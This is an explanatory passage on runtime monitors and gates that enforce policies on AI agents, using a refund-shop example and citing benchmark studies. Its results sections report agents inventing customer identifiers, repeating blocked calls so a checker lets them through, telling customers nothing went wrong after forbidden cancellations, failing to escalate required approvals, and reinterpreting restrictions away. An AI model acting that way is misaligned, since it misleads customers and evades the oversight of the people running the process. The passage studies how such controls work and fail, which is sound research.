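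Their system looks for results that earlier actions do not explain, guesses the hidden rule behind them, and tests that guess in a fresh copy of the environment before relying on it. On this benchmark, its rate of safely completed tasks was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method for improving an agent from its own runs. The refund shop could have the same problem if its accounting software sent a voucher whenever an agent marked an item as damaged. The customer would be compensated twice, although the trace would contain only one approval and one refund. Rereading the order before paying would not help unless somebody had thought to check for vouchers.

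## Processes with incomplete or ambiguous rules

A monitor can read every event correctly and still enforce the wrong rule. The last of the five premises behind a guarantee is that the formal rules are the ones the shop needs, with no missing cases, and written procedures often do not meet this premise. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a health centre in Texas, where the procedure for registering patients lists insurance verification in two separate steps without explaining how to verify the insurance or why staff should do it twice. An agent has only the text to work from, without the answers an experienced clerk may know. The paper reports that such gaps are common in industrial procedures.

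### Four defects in written rules

The shop's rules could be defective in four ways:

- A missing case: the rules send every refund to the card that paid, but the customer's card has expired.
- An ambiguous term: customers may have their money back if a parcel is still missing after a "reasonable delay".
- Conflicting rules: members of the loyalty programme receive refunds on the day they complain, but no refund goes out before the parcel is back.
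- An unfollowed process: the warehouse must inspect every returned parcel, but in practice the staff skip unopened boxes.

The effect of each defect depends on whether the process model is closed, forbidding whatever it does not list, or open, permitting whatever no rule forbids:

| Defect | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Expired card | Blocks a bank transfer to the right customer | Permits a transfer to any account the customer names |
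| "Reasonable delay" | Refuses a customer one day short of the limit the designer picked | Permits a refund after two days if nobody turned the phrase into a rule |
| Same-day refund, or parcel first | Follows whichever path the designer drew | Blocks the refund until the parcel arrives, then reports a missed deadline |
| Skipped inspections | Holds up refunds for unopened boxes | Permits refunds for opened boxes too, if the designer left the inspection out |

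An honest customer whose card has expired may ask for the money to be sent to another account, and a thief would make the same request. A checker that uses the closed model blocks both payments, while one that uses the open model allows both.

When one rule requires a refund and another forbids it, a list of rules contains both, but the monitor can enforce only the prohibition, because it can refuse a refund but cannot make one happen. The refund is therefore always refused, whether or not the shop would have wanted that. A flow chart doesn't show the conflict, because its designer had to draw one path and may never have noticed the other rule.

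These defects also affect how researchers score agents. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines cases where a policy gives no rule or contradictory rules, so a competent agent could justify more than one action. Under one airline policy, agents disagreed about whether a customer may upgrade her cabin to make an unchangeable flight changeable. Benchmarks usually accept only one answer and count the others as errors. Both the airline and retail policies had gaps, but these lowered only the airline scores.

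*PolicyBank* (2026) describes another defect that is harder to spot, in which a clear rule defeats its own purpose. If customers buy travel insurance so they can cancel, but the policy allows cancellation only for a few listed reasons, an agent can follow the rule exactly and still fail the customer.

### Can a written process be complete?

The argument against strict enforcement can be set out in five steps:

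1. The shop writes a finite set of rules before it sees the cases they will govern.
2. Some of those cases will differ in a fact that the rules do not mention.
3. In some of these, that fact determines whether a step is right.
4. A strict enforcer gives the same verdict on two cases that differ only in facts its rules do not mention.
5. The enforcer will therefore treat some pair of cases alike although it should permit the step in one and refuse it in the other, so it will be wrong about one of them.

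The first premise describes how companies normally work, and the fourth is true of any fixed rule. The second and third are empirical claims, and long experience with workflow software supports them. Schonenberg, Mans and colleagues (2008), in *Process Flexibility*, note that a designer may be unable to describe every path through a process because the number of paths is unknown or unlimited. The shop can always add the fact it overlooked, such as the card's expiry date, but that removes only one pair of cases.

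The conclusion does not establish how often the enforcer fails, or whether it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows actions. One reply is that only dangerous steps need complete rules, while harmless ones, such as rereading an order, need none. The rule "No refund above 200 euros without an approval for that order" can be checked on every possible trace, including those with circumstances nobody foresaw, such as an expired card or a burnt coffee machine. If the enforcer blocks an unapproved refund by mistake, a legitimate customer has to wait, but no money is lost.

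This reply mostly succeeds for a refund process, but only if the shop knows which steps are dangerous. Marking an item as damaged may seem harmless, but it pays out money if it makes the accounting software send a voucher. The rule also moves the hard judgement to the approving employee, who may be as unsure as the agent about what counts as a reasonable delay.

A monitor should also refuse a step by default only where refusal does little harm. Schonenberg and colleagues give the example of a hospital that normally evaluates a patient's health before surgery. In a life-threatening emergency, the surgeon should be able to start at once. Skipping the evaluation looks dangerous, but a monitor that blocked surgery until it was done could cause the patient's death.

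### Four kinds of flexibility

Designers of workflow software had to deal with unforeseen cases long before language models. Schonenberg and colleagues distinguish four ways to do it:

| Kind of flexibility | What happens | Refund to an expired card |
|---|---|---|
| By design | The designer includes alternative paths in advance | The model has a branch for bank transfers |
| By deviation | One case departs from the model, which stays the same | An employee skips the card payment and pays by hand |
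| By underspecification | The model has a placeholder that somebody fills in during the case | "Return the money another way" stays undefined until a case needs it |
| By change | Somebody alters the model while cases are running | The shop adds bank transfers to the process |

There are five ways to deviate from a flow chart: undoing a task, redoing it, skipping it, starting an additional copy of it, and invoking a task before its turn. Undoing a task moves the case back to the point before it but does not reverse its effects. If an employee undid issue_refund in the model, the case would return to Approved while the customer kept the money, and the refund agent could then pay her again.

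Case-handling systems, which organise work around the whole case instead of a fixed sequence of tasks, rely heavily on deviation. One of them, FLOWer, fully supported four of the five operations, and insurers used it to process claims. It depends on a knowledgeable employee to decide when skipping a step is sensible. An agent given the same operations could skip the approval, so the shop would have to reserve them for staff or limit them to harmless steps.

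Underspecification suits agents better. Late binding fills the placeholder with a ready-made process fragment selected from a collection, while late modelling also allows a new fragment to be built. For the expired card, the collection might contain a bank transfer with a second identity check, a store credit and a cheque. The agent could choose among them after talking to the customer, and a model checker could examine every fragment before deployment.

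Late modelling would let the agent design the fragment itself. A program would then have to check the new fragment while the case is running, against rules that apply to every fragment, such as a requirement for approval. Schonenberg and colleagues warn that only highly skilled people can build fragments from scratch.

None of the four systems compared offered every kind of flexibility. FLOWer supported deviation but neither placeholders nor changes to a running process. YAWL, a workflow system from university researchers, was the only one with placeholders.

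### How agents cope with vague procedures

SOP-Bench, by Nandi and colleagues (a different benchmark has a nearly identical name), contains procedures that a language model wrote and people reviewed, for tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. To make some procedures harder to follow, the researchers added redundant details, outdated alternatives and unnecessary tools. In the first version, from 2025, two common types of agent completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average.

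ContrAgent did very well on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the early version of that benchmark, states every rule twice, in prose for the agent and in code for the checker. The rules therefore have no gaps, and the benchmark measures whether agents obey complete rules. Success on it is no evidence of what an agent or a monitor does in cases the rules don't cover.

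In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) measured how much vague procedures lower task completion. They rewrote the procedures of SOP-Bench so that each step named its tool and parameters, each decision had a threshold, and unusual cases had explicit instructions. They also marked each requirement with a keyword such as MUST or SHOULD. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 61% of tasks with the original procedures and 83% with the rewritten ones. In early experiments, adding the keywords alone made almost no difference, so the gain seems to have come from filling in the missing details.

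Part of the gain came from runs in which the rewritten procedures let the model infer the right answer without calling the prescribed tools. Counting only runs in which it called at least half of the expected tools, success rose from 61% to 78%. Schabert and Peters had also used pilot tasks from the same benchmark to correct the procedures, which may have raised the score further.

Schabert and Peters then had a server release the procedure one step at a time, which brought the model's raw success rate to 78%. Almost all of the successful runs followed the procedure. However, an agent that sees only the current step cannot use a later step to notice and correct a mistake in the procedure. They compare this with strict checklists for human workers, which make work more consistent but make it harder for people to catch errors in the checklist.

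In one SOP-Bench procedure, a tool that should have compared barcodes with the correct records instead decided whether they matched by testing whether an order number was odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully got the wrong result in 41% of cases, and a monitor that enforced the procedure would have made every agent wrong in those cases. Schabert and Peters left the procedure out of their study.

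### Translating a policy into formal rules

Before a program can enforce a policy, someone has to translate it from prose, and companies are tempted to give this job to a language model. Dantas and colleagues cite a test on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark in which models translate descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although far more were syntactically valid.

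A parser checks only grammar and names, so it can accept a formula that mistranslates a rule. Agentproof's example deployment policy, for instance, accepts a deployment that is approved only afterwards. The shop could catch such mistakes by testing each formula on a few short traces that an employee has marked as permitted or forbidden, including one in which the approval comes too late.

Newer models do much better on individual rules. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, wrote 31 Declare rules for three real processes, a loan application, a farm subsidy and an insurance claim, and phrased each rule in three ways. Seven models translated the sentences back into rules, either one at a time or as paragraphs of 10 or 11 sentences. These are the results for four of the models when the prompt included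 worked examples:

| Model | Single sentences: rules found | Single sentences: output correct | Paragraphs: rules found | Paragraphs: output correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 76% | 95% | 89% |
| OpenAI o3 | 98% | 75% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 77% | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 62% | 59% | 38% | 36% |

These percentages are not comparable with the Planetarium figures, because a planning problem counts as correct only if every part is right. Even at 98% per rule, a policy with 25 rules would be complete only about 60% of the time, if the errors were independent. About a quarter of the best models' output from single sentences was also wrong. In enforcement, a missing rule can let a violation through and an extra rule can block legitimate work, so an employee still has to read the output.

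The sentences in this test were clear, but policies often aren't. In a second test, Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 12 deliberately defective sentences and told the models to ask when something was unclear. One sentence limited "receiving an objection" to a single occurrence, although the process has two kinds of objection. Another prohibited "conflicting actions" without naming them. OpenAI o3 asked a relevant question or declined to write a rule in nearly all cases. GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek Chat consistently wrote rules anyway, so their user would not learn that a sentence was ambiguous.

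The researchers also tried the method at UWV, the Dutch agency for unemployment and disability benefits. An expert described how the agency handles claims, and o3 generated six questions in response. One revealed that the expert had mentioned a step, "Unblock Claim 2", that does not exist in the process. Another concerned clients who receive "between one to three payments". The rule patterns included only "at least one" and "at most one", so the expert agreed to drop the upper limit.

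The answers led to 18 rules. When the expert reviewed a process model built from these rules, the expert noticed that it allowed behaviour that should be impossible, such as repeated repayments, which led to six more rules. A second review led to one more. The expert already knew that this behaviour was forbidden but thought of it only after seeing a diagram that allowed it.

Two of the expert's answers could also conflict. The expert said that a case may end while an accepted claim is still blocked, for instance because the client's bank details are missing, but also that at least one payment follows every acceptance. If the agency blocks a claim before the first payment and the client never replies, the case ends in a way that the expert called acceptable but that breaks the payment rule.

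Regulated industries have to combine rules from several sources, such as manufacturing standards and the EU's AI Act. Rombach and colleagues know of no way to translate such regulations into constraints that can all be enforced together.

### When no rule applies

If an agent reaches a case that the rules don't cover, the program around it can respond in four ways:

| Response | Suitable when | Main risk |
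|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The step is hard to reverse and delay is cheap | A legitimate customer gets stuck |
| Allow and log | The step is easy to reverse | The harm is done before anyone reads the log |
| Ask a person | A person can find out the missing fact | Staff have too many questions and approve by habit |
| Repair the rules | The same gap will come up again | A wrong repair affects every later case |

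The first three can be compared by cost. Let p be the probability that the step is harmful, h the loss if it is, w the loss from refusing a harmless step, and c the cost of asking. The expected costs are:

`allow: p × h`

`refuse: (1 − p) × w`

`ask: c`

Suppose 5% of customers who ask for a transfer to another account are thieves, a wrongful refund loses 340 euros, and turning away an honest customer costs the shop 30 euros in future business. Allowing the transfer costs 17 euros on average, and refusing it costs 28.50 euros. If an employee can settle the question for 5 euros, asking the employee is best. A second get_order call can do almost no harm, so the shop should allow it.

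The calculation assumes that the employee is always right and that the shop can estimate p. For a case nobody foresaw, the shop has to guess p, and a cautious shop would guess high for any step that moves money.

Asking an employee also requires the program to detect the gap in the rules. In a closed model, a call that the rules don't cover has no transition, so the program detects it automatically and can send it to an employee instead of refusing it. In an open model, the program can't distinguish a call that the designers overlooked from one they meant to allow. The shop could therefore use a closed model for tools that pay out money or change records and an open model for the rest.

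*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system for organising events that relies on the agent to detect gaps in the policies. When a speaker sends a message, the coordinating agent can call a tool that checks whether the existing policies cover it. In one example, a professor asks to give her seminar by video call, which no policy mentions, and the system asks the organiser whether to agree or insist that she attend in person. If the agent doesn't call the tool, or the tool misses the gap, the agent answers without asking the organiser.

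### Approvals that a model fails to request

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested whether models escalate the right cases by themselves. The process gives new contact-centre employees access to computer systems. For each of 166 synthetic employee profiles, a model chose one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced, or human approval required. Company policy requires human approval for managers and contractors with high data access, who accounted for 43 of the profiles.

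Qwen2.5, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, requested none of the 43 required approvals. It chose "enhanced" every time, one level too low, which marked these employees as riskier but did not bring in a person. Its decisions about approval were still right in 74% of cases, but only because the other 123 profiles needed no approval. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, erred in the other direction by requesting 10 unnecessary approvals. All 43 sensitive profiles went to a person, 41 because the model proposed it and 2 because its output was invalid and a fixed rule took over.

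The experiment shows what happens when a model has to guess a rule missing from its prompt. Neither model had seen the policy, so the results do not show that they disobey rules. The two small models made different guesses, and both looked reasonable. A stronger model might guess better, but it could not determine the company's actual rule without the policy.

The remedy is a minimum level that ordinary code calculates from the employee's data. For a case e, the final decision is the stricter of the model's proposal and this minimum:

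`decision(e) = max(proposal(e), minimum(e))`

With this minimum in place, all 43 profiles went to a person under both models. Pacella and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, since the code that sets the minimum and the labels used to score it come from the same policy. The minimum can't correct excessive caution, and Llama 3.1 still requested 8 needless approvals in the guarded run.

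When several rules apply to a case, the system uses the strictest minimum. This settles conflicts whenever the options can be ranked from lenient to strict, as levels of approval can. It would not settle the shop's conflict between same-day refunds and waiting for the parcel, because neither is a stricter version of the other.

### Repairing the rules at run time

A program can also change the rules when it detects that they don't fit. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for shields, which rely on assumptions about the environment. Its main example is a mine with a water pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original shield is based on the assumption that high water and methane never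 occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

The repair has four steps:

1. A checker detects that an event has broken an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption enough to allow for what happened.
3. A second program tests whether any strategy can still satisfy all the rules under the weaker assumption.
4. If none can, the learning program weakens the rules as well, and the system builds a new shield.

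In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane. Over ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules in every test, while those with a fixed shield for both original rules never did. The perfect result partly follows from the method, because the scoring used the repaired rules. The agents with the adaptive shield also earned more reward than a fixed controller built from the same repaired rules (−765 against −1,018).

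In the game Seaquest, the researchers made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The adaptive shield kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped some of the goals of reaching divers at certain depths. Agents using this shield scored 58.8 points on average, compared with 75.6 for agents whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification fits the observed event, can be satisfied, and is never stricter than the original. Several repairs can meet these conditions. In the mine, the program could instead have kept the duty to pump and, whenever the water is high, dropped the ban on pumping in methane. That repair would also meet the conditions, but it might cause an explosion. Someone therefore still has to decide which rule matters more.

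The refund process has the same difficulty. The shield for cancelled orders assumes that a completed payment stays completed. Once a provider reverses a payment, the repaired assumption has to allow for reversals. No cancellation is then safe, because a reversal could always follow. If the shop also promises that customers can cancel, the program must weaken either that promise or the rule that protects customers from losing both the product and the money. The repair begins only after the first reversal, when one customer may already have lost both.

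These experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulations, where a bad repair has no real consequences. In a shop, a program could propose the repair and leave the choice to the people responsible for the process.

### How an exception becomes a rule

Schonenberg and colleagues distinguish momentary changes, which affect only selected cases, from evolutionary changes, which affect all new cases. An employee who lets Anna receive her refund by bank transfer makes a momentary change. The change becomes evolutionary when the shop allows refunds by bank transfer whenever a customer's card has expired.

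Turning a single decision into a general rule can lose the conditions that justified it. DoubleAgents stores each answer from the organiser as a policy for later use. In its example, the organiser prefers that the professor attend in person because the audience may be large. If the system stored only the preference, it would also require the professor to attend a seminar with five listeners in person. Similarly, an employee may have approved Anna's transfer because he called her on the number in her file. A rule that left out the call would let a thief use the same exception.

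An agent should not be able to change the rules itself. PolicyBank has agents clarify gaps in their policies from experience, which can help when a rule is too restrictive by accident. But an agent that may reinterpret a restriction can also remove one that the shop wanted, especially after a day of customers arguing against it. Pacella and colleagues keep the policy outside the prompt, in a versioned file that the model never receives. A new version takes effect at the next decision, and the log remains interpretable because each decision was made under a known version.

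Nor should the employee who grants an exception turn it into a rule alone. In drug manufacturing, as Rombach and colleagues note, the person who investigates a deviation cannot also approve the corrective action. The shop could follow the same principle:

1. The employee decides the single case and records the facts that the decision depended on.
2. The owner of the process reviews similar exceptions and drafts a rule that includes those facts.
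3. A program replays past cases under the draft and lists every verdict that would change.
4. A second person approves the rule, and a model checker examines the new process before it goes into use.

Replaying past cases against the draft rules is the easiest way to find a rule that is too broad. If the draft would have permitted ten transfers that employees refused last year, it lacks a condition.

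The shop must also decide what happens to cases that are already running. It can abort them, abort and restart them, let them finish under the old rules, or move them to the matching state in the new process. Suppose it lowers the approval limit for refunds from 200 to 100 euros. A 150-euro refund paid yesterday without approval has no matching state, because the new rules require approval first. The Declare system that Schonenberg and colleagues examined moves a case to the new rules only if its trace so far doesn't violate them, and otherwise lets it finish under the old ones. Yesterday's refund would stand, but a 150-euro refund that the agent hasn't yet paid would need approval.

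## What blocking does to task completion

Under the shop's new limit, the monitor blocks a 150-euro refund that no employee has approved, and the customer is still waiting for her money. Whether she gets it depends on what the agent does next. It may request approval, repeat the blocked call, or tell her that it cannot help. A monitor can therefore stop nearly every violation and still leave most customers' requests unresolved.

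### Blocked, completed, and completed safely

The interception rate is the share of forbidden calls that the monitor blocks. The completion rate is the share of tasks that end with the right result. Safe success is the share of tasks that end with the right result and involve no violations.

Suppose ten customers are each due a refund, and each time the agent first tries to pay without approval. In two cases it pays through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover:

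| Cases | What the agent does | Forbidden calls | Blocked | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets the approval after one refusal, then pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Pays through the uncovered tool | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Tries three times, then gives up | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 | | 24 | 22 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor intercepts 92% of the forbidden calls, but the agent completes only 30% of the tasks, and safe success is 10%. The interception rate depends partly on how often an agent retries after a refusal. If the agent had given up after one refusal in each of the seven failed cases, the rate would have been 80%, with the same outcomes for customers.

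Benchmarks that check only whether the final database is correct measure task completion and can miss policy violations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-Bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy, even though the final database was correct.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured all three quantities on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the first set-up, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also wrote a plan before each step and checked each proposed action. The third added the policy's rules to the checking prompt.

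The verifier was a prompted language model, not a program with fixed rules. When it rejected a proposal, the agent received its criticism and could revise the proposal. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal ran anyway.

For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. (The results section counts this per proposal, while the introduction and conclusion present the 94% as a share of runs.) Safe success stayed below 5% in all but one combination. Each cell gives the completion rate, then safe success:

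| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was between 0 and 2.6% without any verifier and never fell when the researchers added one, so blocking did not cause the low rates. The main cause was invented identifiers, which an audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted the lookup. This agent had no verifier, although Dantas and colleagues write that agents invent identifiers when a monitor blocks the legitimate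 route.

The verifier could do little about such calls, because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94% figure is also very unlikely to include them. If the audit counted only calls that ran, at least 625 of the model's 690 retail runs with a verifier contained an invented identifier. If these were the 6% that got through, the verifier would have blocked about 10,000 calls, but the verifiers issued only about 2,500 rejections across both models and both kinds of task.

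Sah and colleagues see the agents' failure to recover from a rejection as the main bottleneck. But among all runs with a verifier, those with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. These models completed few tasks whether or not the verifier intervened. The rule that let a proposal through after three rejections applied in 28 runs, and counting all of them as failures would remove only one completed task. In a real shop, such a rule would let an agent issue an unapproved refund by proposing it repeatedly.

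The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though some of the extra tokens were used for the plan before each step rather than for the check. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the paper's main finding as "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from one study of one benchmark.

### Gates that raised completion

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can help agents complete tasks. They used the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call. If an agent cancels a ticket that the policy forbids cancelling, the tool reports no error and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

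The researchers wrote four gates, which are short programs that read the database before a call changes it:

- A cancellation must satisfy the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change must respect the customer's allowance.
- The number of passengers in a booking cannot change.
- The agent must have read a record before it writes to it.

The gates raised GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over five runs of each of the 50 tasks. A replication with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%.

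The gates can raise completion because they block forbidden cancellations that would leave the database wrong. When the agent should refuse the customer's request, blocking the call may be all the task requires. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents completed it in all 16 attempts with the gates and at most one in 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

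Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call. Completion rose from 13.8% to 33.1% in those tasks and from 46.7% to 51.7% in the other 24, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues also checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
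| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain in task completion. When the researchers removed one gate at a time from a slightly larger set, only its removal lowered the completion rate. The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the reference solution required. A deterministic gate always returns the same result for the same call, so if it wrongly blocks a call once, it will block that call every time.

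Gates added nothing in the retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. On eight of these tasks, completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made the gates block corrected retries the tools would have accepted.

The 42.0% is a completion rate, not a rate of safe success. The gates encode four rules, and a run could break a different rule, such as the requirement to obtain the customer's consent, and still leave the database in the correct state.

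### Warning the agent or ending its run

Elkoussy and Perez, who also trained a model on their compliance score, tested what happens when the same rules block calls during a run. They gave seven models tasks with synthetic arithmetic tools, and each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the rules only scored the finished run. In the second, the checker blocked a forbidden call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the checker blocked the call and ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each cell gives the average compliance score, then the share of correct answers:

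| Model | No blocking | Warning | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
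| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models but correct answers in only two. The models rarely used the loophole of repeating a blocked call, doing so after about 4% of blocks for wrong arguments and 1% of blocks for wrong order.

Ending the run lowered the share of correct answers for every model. Elkoussy and Perez call it the worst setting for four of the seven models. By their figures, it produced the lowest compliance in three models and the fewest correct answers in five. They also warn that stopping halfway can do damage in a real system. For instance, the shop's customer could be left with a cancelled order and no refund.

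DeepSeek-V4-Pro had found correct answers by routes that the rules did not allow, and blocking those routes lowered its task completion by 23 percentage points. Calling an arithmetic tool in the wrong order does no lasting damage, so the model can still reach the right answer. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail. Blocking is therefore more likely to raise completion when the violation would have made the task fail, and to lower it when the violation is a shortcut that works.

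### Why the results differ

The kind of checker matters too. Im tested gates that used a prompted model as the checker, over 2,160 runs of τ²-Bench. In 11.1% of runs without gates, agents made a change the task did not call for, and the gates did not significantly reduce this share. In the runs Im traced, the summary passed to the checking model left out the order's status and whether the customer had been authenticated, so the model rejected valid requests. Reddy and colleagues' gates read such facts directly from the database.

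The refusal message has a smaller effect. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based checker on τ²-Bench with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the checker, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When the checker reported only that a call had not run, completion fell to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, completion was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without the checker.

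The explanation also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 5.5% of cases after a bare refusal and 9.1% after an explanation. Both figures are low partly because some of the refused actions should never happen.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents recover so poorly because refusals may be rare in the data that models learn from. A refusal would then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake would lead to another unfamiliar situation. No study in their survey tests this hypothesis, but it would fit one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, in which the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

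A checker could also suggest a call that would pass. After their experiment, Sankar and colleagues had a program search for permitted alternatives to 252 calls that the checker had refused because of a wrong argument. It found one for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. For 64 of the 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. The agents never saw the suggestions, but in 22 cases they made the same correction, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with only 7 of the other 66.

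An agent cannot complete a task if the rules leave no permitted way to finish it. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, although it stayed at about 75% in telecom, where tasks rarely require changes. We can learn little about the agents from such a result, so *Permission Denied* (2026) describes an audit to run before scoring coding agents. The researchers replay the benchmark's own solution under the strictest policy and, if that solution fails, try to write one that complies. They call a task "blocked by design" if the policy forbids an action the task requires.

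To measure these effects, a company would have to run the same tasks with and without the monitor. It can count false alarms by replaying old logs through a new monitor, but that is not enough to measure the effects of blocking. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking changes what the agent proposes next, so runs without blocking may not show the real trade-off.

### Will stronger models make the checks unnecessary?

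If an agent always followed the policy, a gate would never have to refuse a call. Larger models seem to come closer to this. In Sankar and colleagues' unguarded runs, a judging model flagged about 15% of the two smallest models' runs for breaking the policy, compared with 5 to 8% of the three larger models' runs.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still gained from Reddy and colleagues' gates, with its completion rate rising from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Some of the refusals may also have been wrong, because the baggage gate was among the gates used. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls may no longer be typical. Agent-C's gains were measured with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,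 which are even older.

A model can be good at a task without following the procedure. Without blocking, Qwen3.5-397B gave the right answer in 98.9% of Elkoussy and Perez's runs but passed only 62.2% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Greater skill can also make an agent more useful to an attacker. In Sankar and colleagues' second benchmark, direct attacks on unguarded agents succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest of the four Qwen3.5 models tested and 74.4% against the largest. They succeeded 40.3% of the time against the newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B, so the trend may not continue.

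A stronger model might do the checking instead of the gate. Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the transcripts of 11 runs in which human reviewers had confirmed a forbidden change, and it passed 6 of them. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct runs.

As agents improve, gates will prevent fewer violations, and a larger share of their refusals will be wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 refunds, of which 1 in 1,000 is unapproved, and the gate wrongly refuses 1 in 200 of the proper ones. The gate would stop 10 unapproved refunds and hold up about 50 proper ones. If 1 in 10 were unapproved, the same gate would stop 1,000 and hold up about 45. A better agent therefore needs a more accurate gate and a quick way for an employee to overrule it.
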